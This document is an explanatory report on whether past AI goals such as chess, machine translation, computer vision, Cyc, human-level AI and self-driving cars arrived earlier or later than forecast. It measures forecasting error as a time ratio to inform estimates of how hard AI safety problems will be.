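# Were past AI goals harder or easier than predicted, and what does the record imply for AI safety problems?

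## How to tell whether a difficulty was underestimated or overestimated

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have often publicly predicted when machines would be able to translate between languages, drive cars, or do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Many of the predicted dates passed with the goal still far off. Some well-known recent goals, such as beating the best Go players and predicting the shapes of proteins, were reached sooner than most forecasters expected.

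AI safety research is a younger field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its central problems are unsolved, and anyone who funds or plans work on them has to guess how hard they will be. The record of past AI goals is an obvious place to look for ways to correct those guesses. A researcher who expects a problem to take ten years might plan for forty if past goals mostly came late, or for five if recent goals came early.

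When Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, people told him that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped and that projections at the time were therefore likely to be too optimistic. He went back to the original sources and found that the early optimism was real, but that later writers commonly exaggerate the best-known examples of it. Correcting for past errors therefore requires measuring them first.

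### Terms

A *difficulty estimate* is a prediction of how much time or effort a goal will take. A *difficulty prior* is the set of probabilities a person gives to different levels of difficulty before studying a problem in detail. For example, someone might give an unfamiliar problem a 20% chance of being solved within five years, a 50% chance of taking five to thirty years, and a 30% chance of taking longer. One case can show that an estimate was wrong, but it takes many to show that a prior was wrong, because outcomes with a 20% chance do happen.

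A *reference class* is the set of past cases a person uses as a guide to a new one. The choice matters a great deal here because machine translation and driving suggest longer estimates, while Go and protein structure suggest shorter ones.

The *error factor* is the time a goal took after the prediction, divided by the time predicted. A *late goal* is one that people reached after the predicted date, or had still not reached when that date passed. Its error factor is above 1, and the forecaster underestimated its difficulty. An *early goal* has a factor below 1, and the forecaster overestimated its difficulty. An *unresolved forecast* is one whose goal nobody has reached and whose date has not passed, so its error is not yet known. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that the advance he was waiting for would take "five to 500 years", so that goal cannot count as late before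 2477.

Unresolved forecasts can distort a count. Suppose that in 2015 a hundred people predicted that various goals would be reached around 2050. Before 2050, an observer can score only the forecasts whose goals were reached early, because a goal cannot be counted as late until its predicted date has passed. A tally of recent long-range forecasts will therefore lean towards "early" for a time, whatever the forecasters' real tendency.

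### Two forecasts about chess

Chess is a convenient first case because a match has a score and the dates are on record. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, prints an address that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America on November 14, 1957. The address contained four predictions for the next ten years, which are reproduced in a blog post, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The first was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

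IBM's chess machine Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on May 11, 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*). The score was 3½ to 2½ (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). The match came thirty-nine and a half years after the banquet instead of the predicted ten, an error factor of 3.95. Simon had given nearly the same figure before the match. In an interview with Stewart (1994, *Herbert A. Simon*), he said that he was off "by a factor of four" and that the goal would take forty years. This correctly moved his forecast to 1997.

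McCarthy made the other forecast at a cocktail party in Edinburgh in August 1968, after losing a friendly game to David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion. He said that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 against this, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy's own statement of the terms, in a Creative Computing column (1984), was that no program would win a match against him within ten years.

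Levy won the bet in August 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe, at an exhibition in Toronto. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records the match, and The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3½ to 1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University.

| Goal | Forecast made | Time given | Goal reached | Time taken | Error factor |
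|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | November 1957 | 10 years | May 1997 | 39.5 years | about 4 |
| A program wins a match against Levy | August 1968 | 10 years | 1989 | about 21 years | about 2 |
| A program wins one serious game against Levy | no such bet | 10 years, if counted from August 1968 | August 1978 | 10 years | 1 |

Nobody bet on the goal in the bottom row, but it shows how much the result depends on the terms of a bet. Chess 4.7 drew the first game in Toronto and won the fourth, so McCarthy and Michie would have won a bet on a single game, though only in its last month. The factor of 2 is also an upper estimate. The first program able to beat Levy probably appeared between 1984, when he beat Cray Blitz 4–0, and 1989, when he lost to Deep Thought. That would put the factor between about 1.6 and 2.1.

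McCarthy and Michie lost their bet, but Levy had also underestimated the programs. *David Levy*, a biography reposted on JewAge, quotes him as writing that his 1978 opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" when the bet began. In 1996, according to the same biography, he was sure that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue in every game, but Kasparov lost the first one. Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference disagreed about whether any machine would ever beat the best human at chess, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. A machine did so in 1997, which was later than Simon had forecast, but any panelist who had answered "never" had overestimated the difficulty. It therefore makes little sense to call chess harder or easier than predicted without naming who predicted what, and when.

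The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew a gloomier rule from the same history. Hofstadter's law, from his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is that a task always takes longer than one expects, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. He illustrated it with computer chess, where people used to say that a champion program was ten years away, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. Someone who kept repeating "ten years" would have had an error factor of 4 in 1957, 3 in 1967 and 2 in 1977, but would have been exactly right in 1987, and in 1992 the estimate would have been twice the actual wait. The law describes the first decades of computer chess well, but using it to correct an estimate would mean lengthening the estimate forever, since none would ever be long enough.

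### Why a factor instead of a number of years

Simon's ten-year forecast missed by about thirty years. That is a large error, but a three-hundred-year forecast that missed by the same amount would be very good. Dividing the time taken by the time predicted makes forecasts of different lengths comparable.

Averaging errors in years also makes forecasters as a group look too optimistic even when they are not, because a goal expected in ten years can come at most ten years early but any number of years late. Suppose two goals were each expected to take ten years, and one took twenty while the other took five. The forecasts were off by factors of 2 and ½, which are equal and opposite errors. In years, though, one goal was ten late and the other five early, which averages to two and a half years late. The geometric mean of the factors avoids this bias, since √(2 × ½) = 1, but their ordinary average,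 1.25, does not.

Some early forecasters already thought in these terms. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (quoted in Muehlhauser), or about 13 to 30 years. The top of Good's range is 2.25 times the bottom, while the top of McCarthy's "five to 500 years" is a hundred times the bottom. McCarthy's forecast is therefore much more likely to be right, but much less useful to anyone deciding what to fund.

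The error factor is less useful for short forecasts. A project promised in one month and delivered in four has the same error factor as Simon's chess forecast, but we plainly shouldn't draw the same lesson from both misses. We therefore need to report the length of the original forecast alongside the factor.

### Calendar time and effort

An estimate in years combines a guess about how much work a goal needs with a guess about how fast people will do it. If the pace is steady, the two errors multiply:

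error factor = (work needed ÷ work expected) × (pace expected ÷ actual pace)

Simon defended the timing of his chess forecast by telling Stewart that he had thought the field so exciting that effort on computer chess would increase hugely, "and there wasn't" any such increase. He called this his "alibi". It may be true, but he offered it thirty-seven years later and gave no figures for the effort he had expected, so there is little to check it against. McCarthy, in the same 1977 remark as his "five to 500 years", jokingly estimated the effort needed as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first.

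When yearly effort is growing, a goal can arrive early even if it takes more work than predicted. Suppose a forecaster expects a goal to take ten years at the present level of effort, but it really needs four times as much work. At a constant level of effort, it would take forty years. If yearly effort instead unexpectedly doubles every two years, the goal arrives in a little under eight years, with an error factor of about 0.8. An early arrival therefore does not prove that the problem was easier than people thought, because it may have been harder but received far more money and machinery than anyone planned for.

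Growth on that scale is common in computing. According to The Chesspedia, Chess 4.7 examined 3,000 positions a second in 1978, and Deep Blue examined 200 million in 1997, about 67,000 times as many. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1963 that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are more often than not "far too conservative".

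How much of the chess result came from speed is disputed. In their part of the article by Seirawan and colleagues, Simon and Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's speed only doubled between its 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov. Each additional move by one player multiplied the positions to examine by four or five, so doubling the speed let Deep Blue look only about half a move further ahead. They credited most of the improvement to better chess knowledge. Yet Gobet (2001), in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, reports that Simon was disappointed that an approach based essentially on brute force had succeeded. The two accounts are compatible if speed produced most of the progress over the decades and knowledge produced most of it in the final year, but nobody has a clean way to separate their contributions over the forty years.

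### What can reverse a verdict

The most common problem in judging a past prediction is that its goal was vague. In 1957 Simon's third prediction was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". It had no *resolution criterion*, meaning a stated test for judging a forecast right or wrong. In 1994 he counted it as fulfilled because he had played computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, who found them aesthetically interesting. But in the 1957 address he had reported that a competent judge found music by the Illinois computer "aesthetically interesting". By his 1994 test, the goal had practically been met when he made the prediction, but by a stricter reading of "critics" and "considerable", it may have been met decades late. Simon graded his own predictions generously. In *citation needed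 for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

A goal can also change after the forecast. Simon complained to Stewart that when a computer played good chess, people asked whether it could do hopscotch. His complaint was fair, but some early researchers had themselves treated chess as more than a game. According to an account that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess would reach the core of human intellectual behaviour. The error factor is 4 if the goal was chess, but if the goal was that core, which Deep Blue did not reach, the factor was at least 4 in 1997 and still rising. Some doubted that Deep Blue had met even the chess goal. Crocker (1997) argued in *Re*, a mailing-list post, that Simon's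 prize was still unclaimed, because Deep Blue's makers had tuned it to beat Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship.

Later writers have misreported several of the field's early forecasts. The Encyclopedia.com entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* gives Simon's 1957 goal as beating "a grand master" rather than becoming world champion, which is much harder. Machines beat two respected grandmasters in 1989, so that version of the forecast would have a factor of about 3. Gobet states the goal correctly but puts the time taken at thirty years, which also gives a factor of 3. These errors are small, but errors of the same size could make a late goal look early if it was met closer to the predicted date.

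### What each kind of evidence can show

Original documents show what a forecaster wrote and when, which corrects any misreporting. They are a poor guide to what most researchers believed, because people publish and remember the bold forecasts. Systems in daily use, such as self-driving taxis and software that reads medical scans, show whether a goal was met in practice or only in a demonstration. Progress on Go and protein structure prediction shows that forecasters can also overestimate difficulty, but two successes are too few to tell how often they do.

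Determining whether forecasters usually underestimate or overestimate difficulty requires many forecasts. Collections of published predictions and surveys of experts provide them, but many of these forecasts are still unresolved, and the choice of which predictions to collect and whom to ask may bias the sample. Forecasting contests are stricter, because the organisers fix the question, the date and the resolution criterion in advance and then score every answer. However, their questions usually run for only a few years and often concern a score on a standard test, which may be weak evidence about a problem that takes decades. The closest comparison is the history of safety research itself, where people have estimated the difficulty of the same problems this report considers. That history is short, and few of the field's goals came with a test for whether they had been reached.

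## What the early documents promised, and when the goals were reached

Several of the best-known early AI documents give no date or test for the goal that later writers criticise them for missing. For goals that nobody has reached yet, the error factors below are calculated up to October 2026 and will keep rising.

### Dartmouth, 1956

The meeting that gave AI its name took place at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months working together on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". They also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence,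 but gave no date for this. Their claim was narrower than in a common retelling, which has the organisers expecting to build a thinking machine in two months.

The proposal lists seven areas of work, from networks of artificial neurons to the role of randomness in creative thought, but doesn't say what result would count as a "significant advance" in any of them. The forecast also depended on a carefully selected group working on the problems together for a summer, which never happened. McCarthy recalled in a memoir, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), that he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, and that the money came only in December, when most people already had firm summer plans. Some of the invited researchers never came, and almost all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. "There was no real joint work", he wrote, and nobody produced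 a report.

McCarthy could trace two later results to the meeting: a program for proving geometry theorems, which a team at IBM finished by 1959, and part of the thinking behind Lisp, the programming language he started in 1958. A generous reader could call these a significant advance that came two or three years late, but a strict reader would say the prediction can't be scored because its condition wasn't met, so the two would not agree on an error factor.

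McCarthy gave different reasons for the disappointment. In 1987 he wrote mostly about money and timetables. At a 2006 conference, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, he said the main reason was that "AI is harder than we thought".

The proposal's judgement about hardware has held up worse than the forecast. McCarthy and colleagues allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Minsky went further on a 1961 panel, saying it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s mainframe, could match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Nobody has obtained broad human-like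 ability from hardware nearly as limited as the 704. This does not prove Minsky wrong, since someone might still find the right program, but it suggests that the founders underestimated the hardware AI would need as well as the time.

### The Summer Vision Project, 1966

According to a similar legend about computer vision, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1966 thought object recognition simple enough to give to undergraduates as a summer project. A message to a mailing list at the University of California, Santa Barbara, marked the fiftieth anniversary in 2016.

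The document behind the story is a memo dated July 7, 1966. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, set out the work in stages:

- In July, the program was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Each face would have a uniform colour or texture, and the background would be plain.
- In August, it was to handle objects of the same shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then move on to tools and cups.
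- The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known objects.

Papert hoped the result would be "a significant part of a visual system" and a landmark in pattern recognition, but he did not promise to solve vision.

In *50 years of computer vision*, Turk (2016) replied to the mailing-list message with a correction he had heard from Minsky in a class. According to Minsky, the group was "not so naïve", and the memo described a specific early project, not object recognition in general. The group put Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, in charge partly to get a fresh perspective. The account is second-hand, and Minsky had a reputation to defend, but the memo supports him on scope, because a program with a fixed vocabulary needs to recognise only the objects on its list. The legend is closer to the truth on timing, since Papert assigned three people to object identification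 and gave no hint that this part would have to wait until after the summer.

There is little sign that the summer's programs got far. One of the students who wrote them later said in a short note, *Summer Vision Programs*, that he did not remember the document describing his work and called it "of no technical interest".

Papert did not say how accurate a program had to be to succeed, so the dates when researchers reached each stage are approximate. Work on plain blocks had already begun. Turk dates the birth of computer vision to Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis on the perception of solid objects. By the end of 1970, MIT researchers had a robot that could look at a simple stack of blocks and build a copy. Recognising a particular printed packet in a cluttered scene became practical around 1999, when David Lowe published a method for matching small, distinctive patches of an image. Programs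 that could name everyday objects such as cups and tools, whatever their exact shape, became reliable only after 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

The August goals therefore took between thirty-three and forty-six years instead of eight weeks. The forecast was off by a factor of hundreds, but that factor is not very informative because the forecast was so short. The gaps between the stages are more informative. Papert expected cigarette packs to follow plain bricks by a few weeks, and cups to follow soon after. Plain bricks took a few years, and the other two took decades. He misjudged how much harder each step was than the one before, and success with bricks would not have revealed the mistake.

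### Machine translation

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The system had 250 words and six rules. *Electronic Translation* (1954), an article in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, explains one of the rules. Russian puts the words in "major general" in the opposite order, so the linguists attached the code 21 to the Russian word for "general" and the code 110 to the word for "major". When the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order.

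Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor who led the project, then predicted that in "five, perhaps three years", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end of a machine and take an English book out at the other. He expected the work to start with separate dictionaries for each technical field, and estimated that translating scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. Hutchins (2004) reports another version of the estimate, in which a hundred rules would govern 20,000 words.

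The historian John Hutchins collected the newspaper reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. They all stressed how limited the experiment was, and the Christian Science Monitor printed both Dostert's forecast and his warning about the Russian book. Yet the same newspaper reported that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be translating all languages within a few years. The demonstration was also smaller than the press release suggested. The release mentioned more than sixty sentences, but Hutchins found only twelve in all the reports of the time, and he suspects that the organisers may have cut the event short.

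Even Dostert's careful prediction came true later than he said, though how much later depends on what "important functional areas" means. The table uses his range of three to five years.

| Reading of the goal | Reached | Time taken | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough translations of Russian technical texts in regular government use (the US Air Force adopts the Systran program) | 1970 | 16 years | 3 to 5 |
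| Translations in one narrow field that need little correction (Canadian weather bulletins, with the METEO program) | 1977 | 23 years | 5 to 8 |
| Fluent translation of general text in many languages (Google moves its service to neural networks) | 2016 | 62 years | 12 to 21 |

Dostert had spoken of several languages, but Systran and METEO each began with one pair, so the top two rows make his prediction look more accurate than it was.

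Some of the delay came from reduced effort. In 1966 a US government advisory committee known as ALPAC found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect" (Muehlhauser quotes this from a standard textbook). According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. But the committee was reacting to a forecast that had already failed, since even Dostert's later date had passed seven years earlier. Even without those twenty years, general translation took forty-two years, more than eight times Dostert's upper figure.

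Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the field's best-known critic, erred in the opposite direction. In 1951, at MIT, he became the first person to hold an academic post in machine translation, and he organised the 1952 conference where Dostert went from sceptic to believer. By 1960 Bar-Hillel had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A human translator knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A machine would need to know the sizes of things too, and facts about everything else a text might mention. Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia was absurd.

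Bar-Hillel was right that Dostert's rules would not be enough. Claude Shannon reached a similar view in 1963, when he called the results so far "only mediocre" and wrote that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, but he expected this step only to "take some time and significant innovation". Language models now usually translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly. They can also turn a Russian book into a readable English one, which Dostert said in 1954 was not yet possible. Professional translators still check legal, medical and literary work, and quality is lower in languages with little written text, so whether machine translation has reached Bar-Hillel's "high quality" depends on who is judging. But his claim that it was "impossible" no longer looks defensible for ordinary prose in the major languages.

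### Cyc, a forecast in person-years

In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to build something very like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His project, Cyc, began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium. Companies were then buying *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. These systems failed badly on anything their builders had not foreseen, and Lenat thought that writing down common sense by hand would fix this.

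Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, showed how much knowledge had to be written down. They took two sentences from John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect them, a machine must know that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. That requires knowing that news of famous people spreads, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that only the living can react to news. The team kept asking why each of these was true and ended up entering a list of basic human goals.

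They also gave an unusually explicit estimate of the work. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At a "conservative" rate of one paragraph per person per day, entering it would take about 150 person-years, which implies 200 working days a year. They expected to finish, or come close, in roughly a decade. The person-year figure covered only the data-entry staff. The researchers planned to enter the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge themselves, much more slowly.

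The plan included a way to check progress, and no other forecast in this section is as clear about what would count against it. In the autumn of 1985, the average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. If it did not, the store of common sense might keep growing without limit.

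Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, then moved the end date, arguing that the project might conclude in another five years. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million hand-written statements and a person-century of effort. By his death in 2023, the team had spent more than 2,000 person-years and written more than 25 million rules, according to an obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the cost at $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start learning by reading and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened, despite Lenat's repeated predictions.

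Measured in years from 1985, Cyc's error factor is about 4 and rising. Measured in effort, it depends heavily on which estimate one uses. Dividing the 2,000 person-years spent by an early estimate of 150 gives about 13, but the comparison is unfair because that estimate covered only a desk encyclopedia and left out the researchers' own work. Reference works often cite a 1986 estimate of 250,000 rules. Some give the effort for it as 350 person-years, which makes the factor about 6. Others give at least 1,000 and probably twice that, which makes it between 1 and 2. If the highest figure is right, Lenat predicted the effort almost exactly, but the machine still did not do what he expected. It also took 25 million rules, a hundred times the 1986 estimate.

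By 1995, when the original decade was over, the Cyc project had used only about 100 person-years, less than it had budgeted for data entry alone. Cyc was late at that point partly because the work had gone more slowly than planned. But twenty times as much work over the following decades did not fix the problem, which suggests that the method was also at fault. Language models have since learned a good deal of everyday common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as rules. An estimate of how long one method will take can therefore be far too low even when another method can reach the goal.

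### Human-level AI

In the 1957 address that contained his chess forecast, Simon also predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" match the range the human mind had tackled. He gave no date, so there is no factor to compute.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted forecasts in the field, but Muehlhauser doubts that it means what it seems to. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

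Read in context, Simon's forecast about what machines would be able to do is as bold as the famous quotation suggests, but he did not predict a world without jobs by 1980. He wrote that machines would be able to do any work "technologically" and that people would still do some of it "economically". In economics, one party can have a comparative advantage in a task even if the other is better at everything, because comparative advantage depends on where each party's time is worth most.

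I. J. Good made several forecasts, which show how his views changed. His 1959 estimate of twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Nearly all the difficulty in this argument is in building the lizard-level machine, and Good did not separately estimate how long that would take.

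| Forecast | Goal | Predicted date | Error factor by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1979 (range about 1972 to 1989) | about 3.4 (2.2 from the end of the range) |
| Simon, 1960 | machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | about 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | a machine that designs better machines and sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | about 4 |
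| Good, 1965 | a machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities | before 2001 ("more probable than not") | at least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967 | the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "within a generation", taken here as 25 to 30 years | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Good, 1970 | the same goal as in 1965 | 1994, give or take ten years | about 2.3 (1.6 from the end of the range) |

People disagree about whether today's best systems already meet some of the looser descriptions, such as Good's "really useful artificial brain". This hardly affects the table, because the factor for such a row is close to final if a system of the past few years met the description, and a minimum if none has.

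In 1959 Good predicted that the goal would be reached in 1979, and in 1970 he predicted 1994, so his estimate of the time remaining grew from 20 years to 24. How late Minsky's forecasts are depends heavily on their wording. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". If he meant his own lifetime, which ended in 2016, the forecast is so far late by a factor of only about 1.2, and because he said "may", it could never have been strictly wrong. In 1967 he replaced "may" with "I am convinced" and a lifetime with a generation, and that forecast is late by a factor of at least 2.

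In November 1970, Life magazine published a still bolder forecast attributed to Minsky. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years", and expecting it to reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Taken at face value, this forecast has an error factor of between 7 and 19, the largest of any human-level forecast here.

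Muehlhauser gives good reasons not to take the quotation at face value. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print, circulated a rebuttal, and said in an interview published in 1997 that it was "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and had invented quotations or taken them out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot, once programmed with basic instructions, could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

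Minsky's account of what he did believe is weaker evidence. He said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. That range also fits poorly with what Minsky published under his own name in 1967. Even without the Life quotation, the most extreme forecast on record, Minsky does not look like a cautious forecaster.

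The evidence for McCarthy's forecast is similarly uncertain. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That would mean the goal has taken more than 6 times as long as predicted, but Moravec was writing twenty-five years later, and Muehlhauser did not find a dated forecast from McCarthy himself.

### How much of the "late" pattern survives

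The original documents don't support the most ridiculous stories of failed predictions. Nobody at Dartmouth promised machine intelligence in a summer, Papert did not promise to solve vision, and Minsky probably did not promise a human-level machine by 1978. Dostert's five-year prediction applied to certain fields, not to "all languages".

Later exaggerations made the errors in these forecasts look larger, but the original forecasts were also too optimistic. Where an original document predicts success by a date that can be checked, the goal took at least 1.6 times as long as predicted, even on a generous reading, and usually 2 to 5 times as long.

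The six forecasts in the table on human-level AI come from only three men, though, and Good made four of them. Most early AI papers contained no timeline, and Muehlhauser suggests that most early researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky.

Some of the sceptics who spoke up were more accurate. In 1961 Shannon said that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and the work was spread across many of them. He thought such a computer might be very hard to design, but his description fits a modern neural network fairly well. At the same event Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher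 Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI's methods, which Muehlhauser judges to have been largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He admits he cannot know this, because he read the arguments already knowing how the next fifty years went. If he is right, a careful funder in the 1960s could have avoided much of the error even without a record of past forecasts.

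Some sceptics were as wrong as the optimists. In 1960 Bar-Hillel called high-quality machine translation impossible, and in 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it. A funder who believed them would have given up on a goal that people eventually reached. Shannon did better than both camps because he identified what was missing, a machine with some grasp of meaning, and declined to predict when anyone would build one.

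## Self-driving cars and radiology: forecasts against deployed systems

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the two researchers on board worked the pedals. Members of the public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel twenty-five years later. The forecasters in this section, like Dostert in 1954, had seen a working demonstration, and they were predicting how long it would take to make the technology reliable.

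### What the forecasters promised

When California's governor visited Google on September 25, 2012, to sign a bill on testing driverless cars, co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He also predicted that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. He didn't say where the cars would drive, so a taxi service in one mapped city would fulfill his predictions.

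Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, set a harder goal in his March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. His eldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence "in four and a half years", and Urmson said his team was committed "to making sure that doesn't happen". A car that replaces a licence has to go nearly everywhere a teenager would want to drive. Urmson was making a commitment more than a forecast, but MyJoyOnline reported it as a plan to make the technology standard on roads within five years.

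Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised the most. In March 2015 he and Nvidia's chief executive called self-driving cars "solved" (Berman 2015, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk and Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang declare self-driving cars*). That December he said, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years." He meant Teslas that could drive on any road, in any conditions, with less risk of an accident than a human driver (Korosec 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*).

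Fifteen months earlier Musk had said five or six years, and in October 2015 he said three. Electrek (2015) reports that he had just suggested judging AI's progress by whether one's predicted dates were moving closer or further away. By that test, progress was speeding up. But his earliest estimate, which pointed to 2019 or 2020, was the least wrong of the three.

In April 2019 Elon Musk said of Tesla, "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." In January 2026 he expected Tesla's robotaxis to be "very widespread by the end of this year within the U.S." (Quartz, 2026). In his latest forecast, at Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026, he said he would be shocked if Tesla's self-driving software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, although regulators would decide where people could use it (Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk*, 2026). *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident"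 Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) puts his confidence at 99%. Between December 2015 and December 2026, his predicted date moved ten years later.

The 2027 forecast is unresolved, as is a November 2015 forecast that within 15 to 20 years it would be "quite unusual to see cars that don't have full autonomy" (Fortune, 2015).

### What is on the road

Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it was carrying passengers in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). By December it was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in total.

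Waymo's cars still depend on people. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months before it began returning to them at the end of July.

Tesla is several years behind. In January 2026 it began running some robotaxis in Austin with no employee on board, but Tesla employees were reportedly following in other cars (Hurd 2026, *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*). By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In October the service covered parts of six American metropolitan areas, mostly at low speed and away from freeways, and every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver (Clubic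 2026, *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*). At the end of the year, Tesla staff were still moving stuck vehicles remotely, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics 2026).

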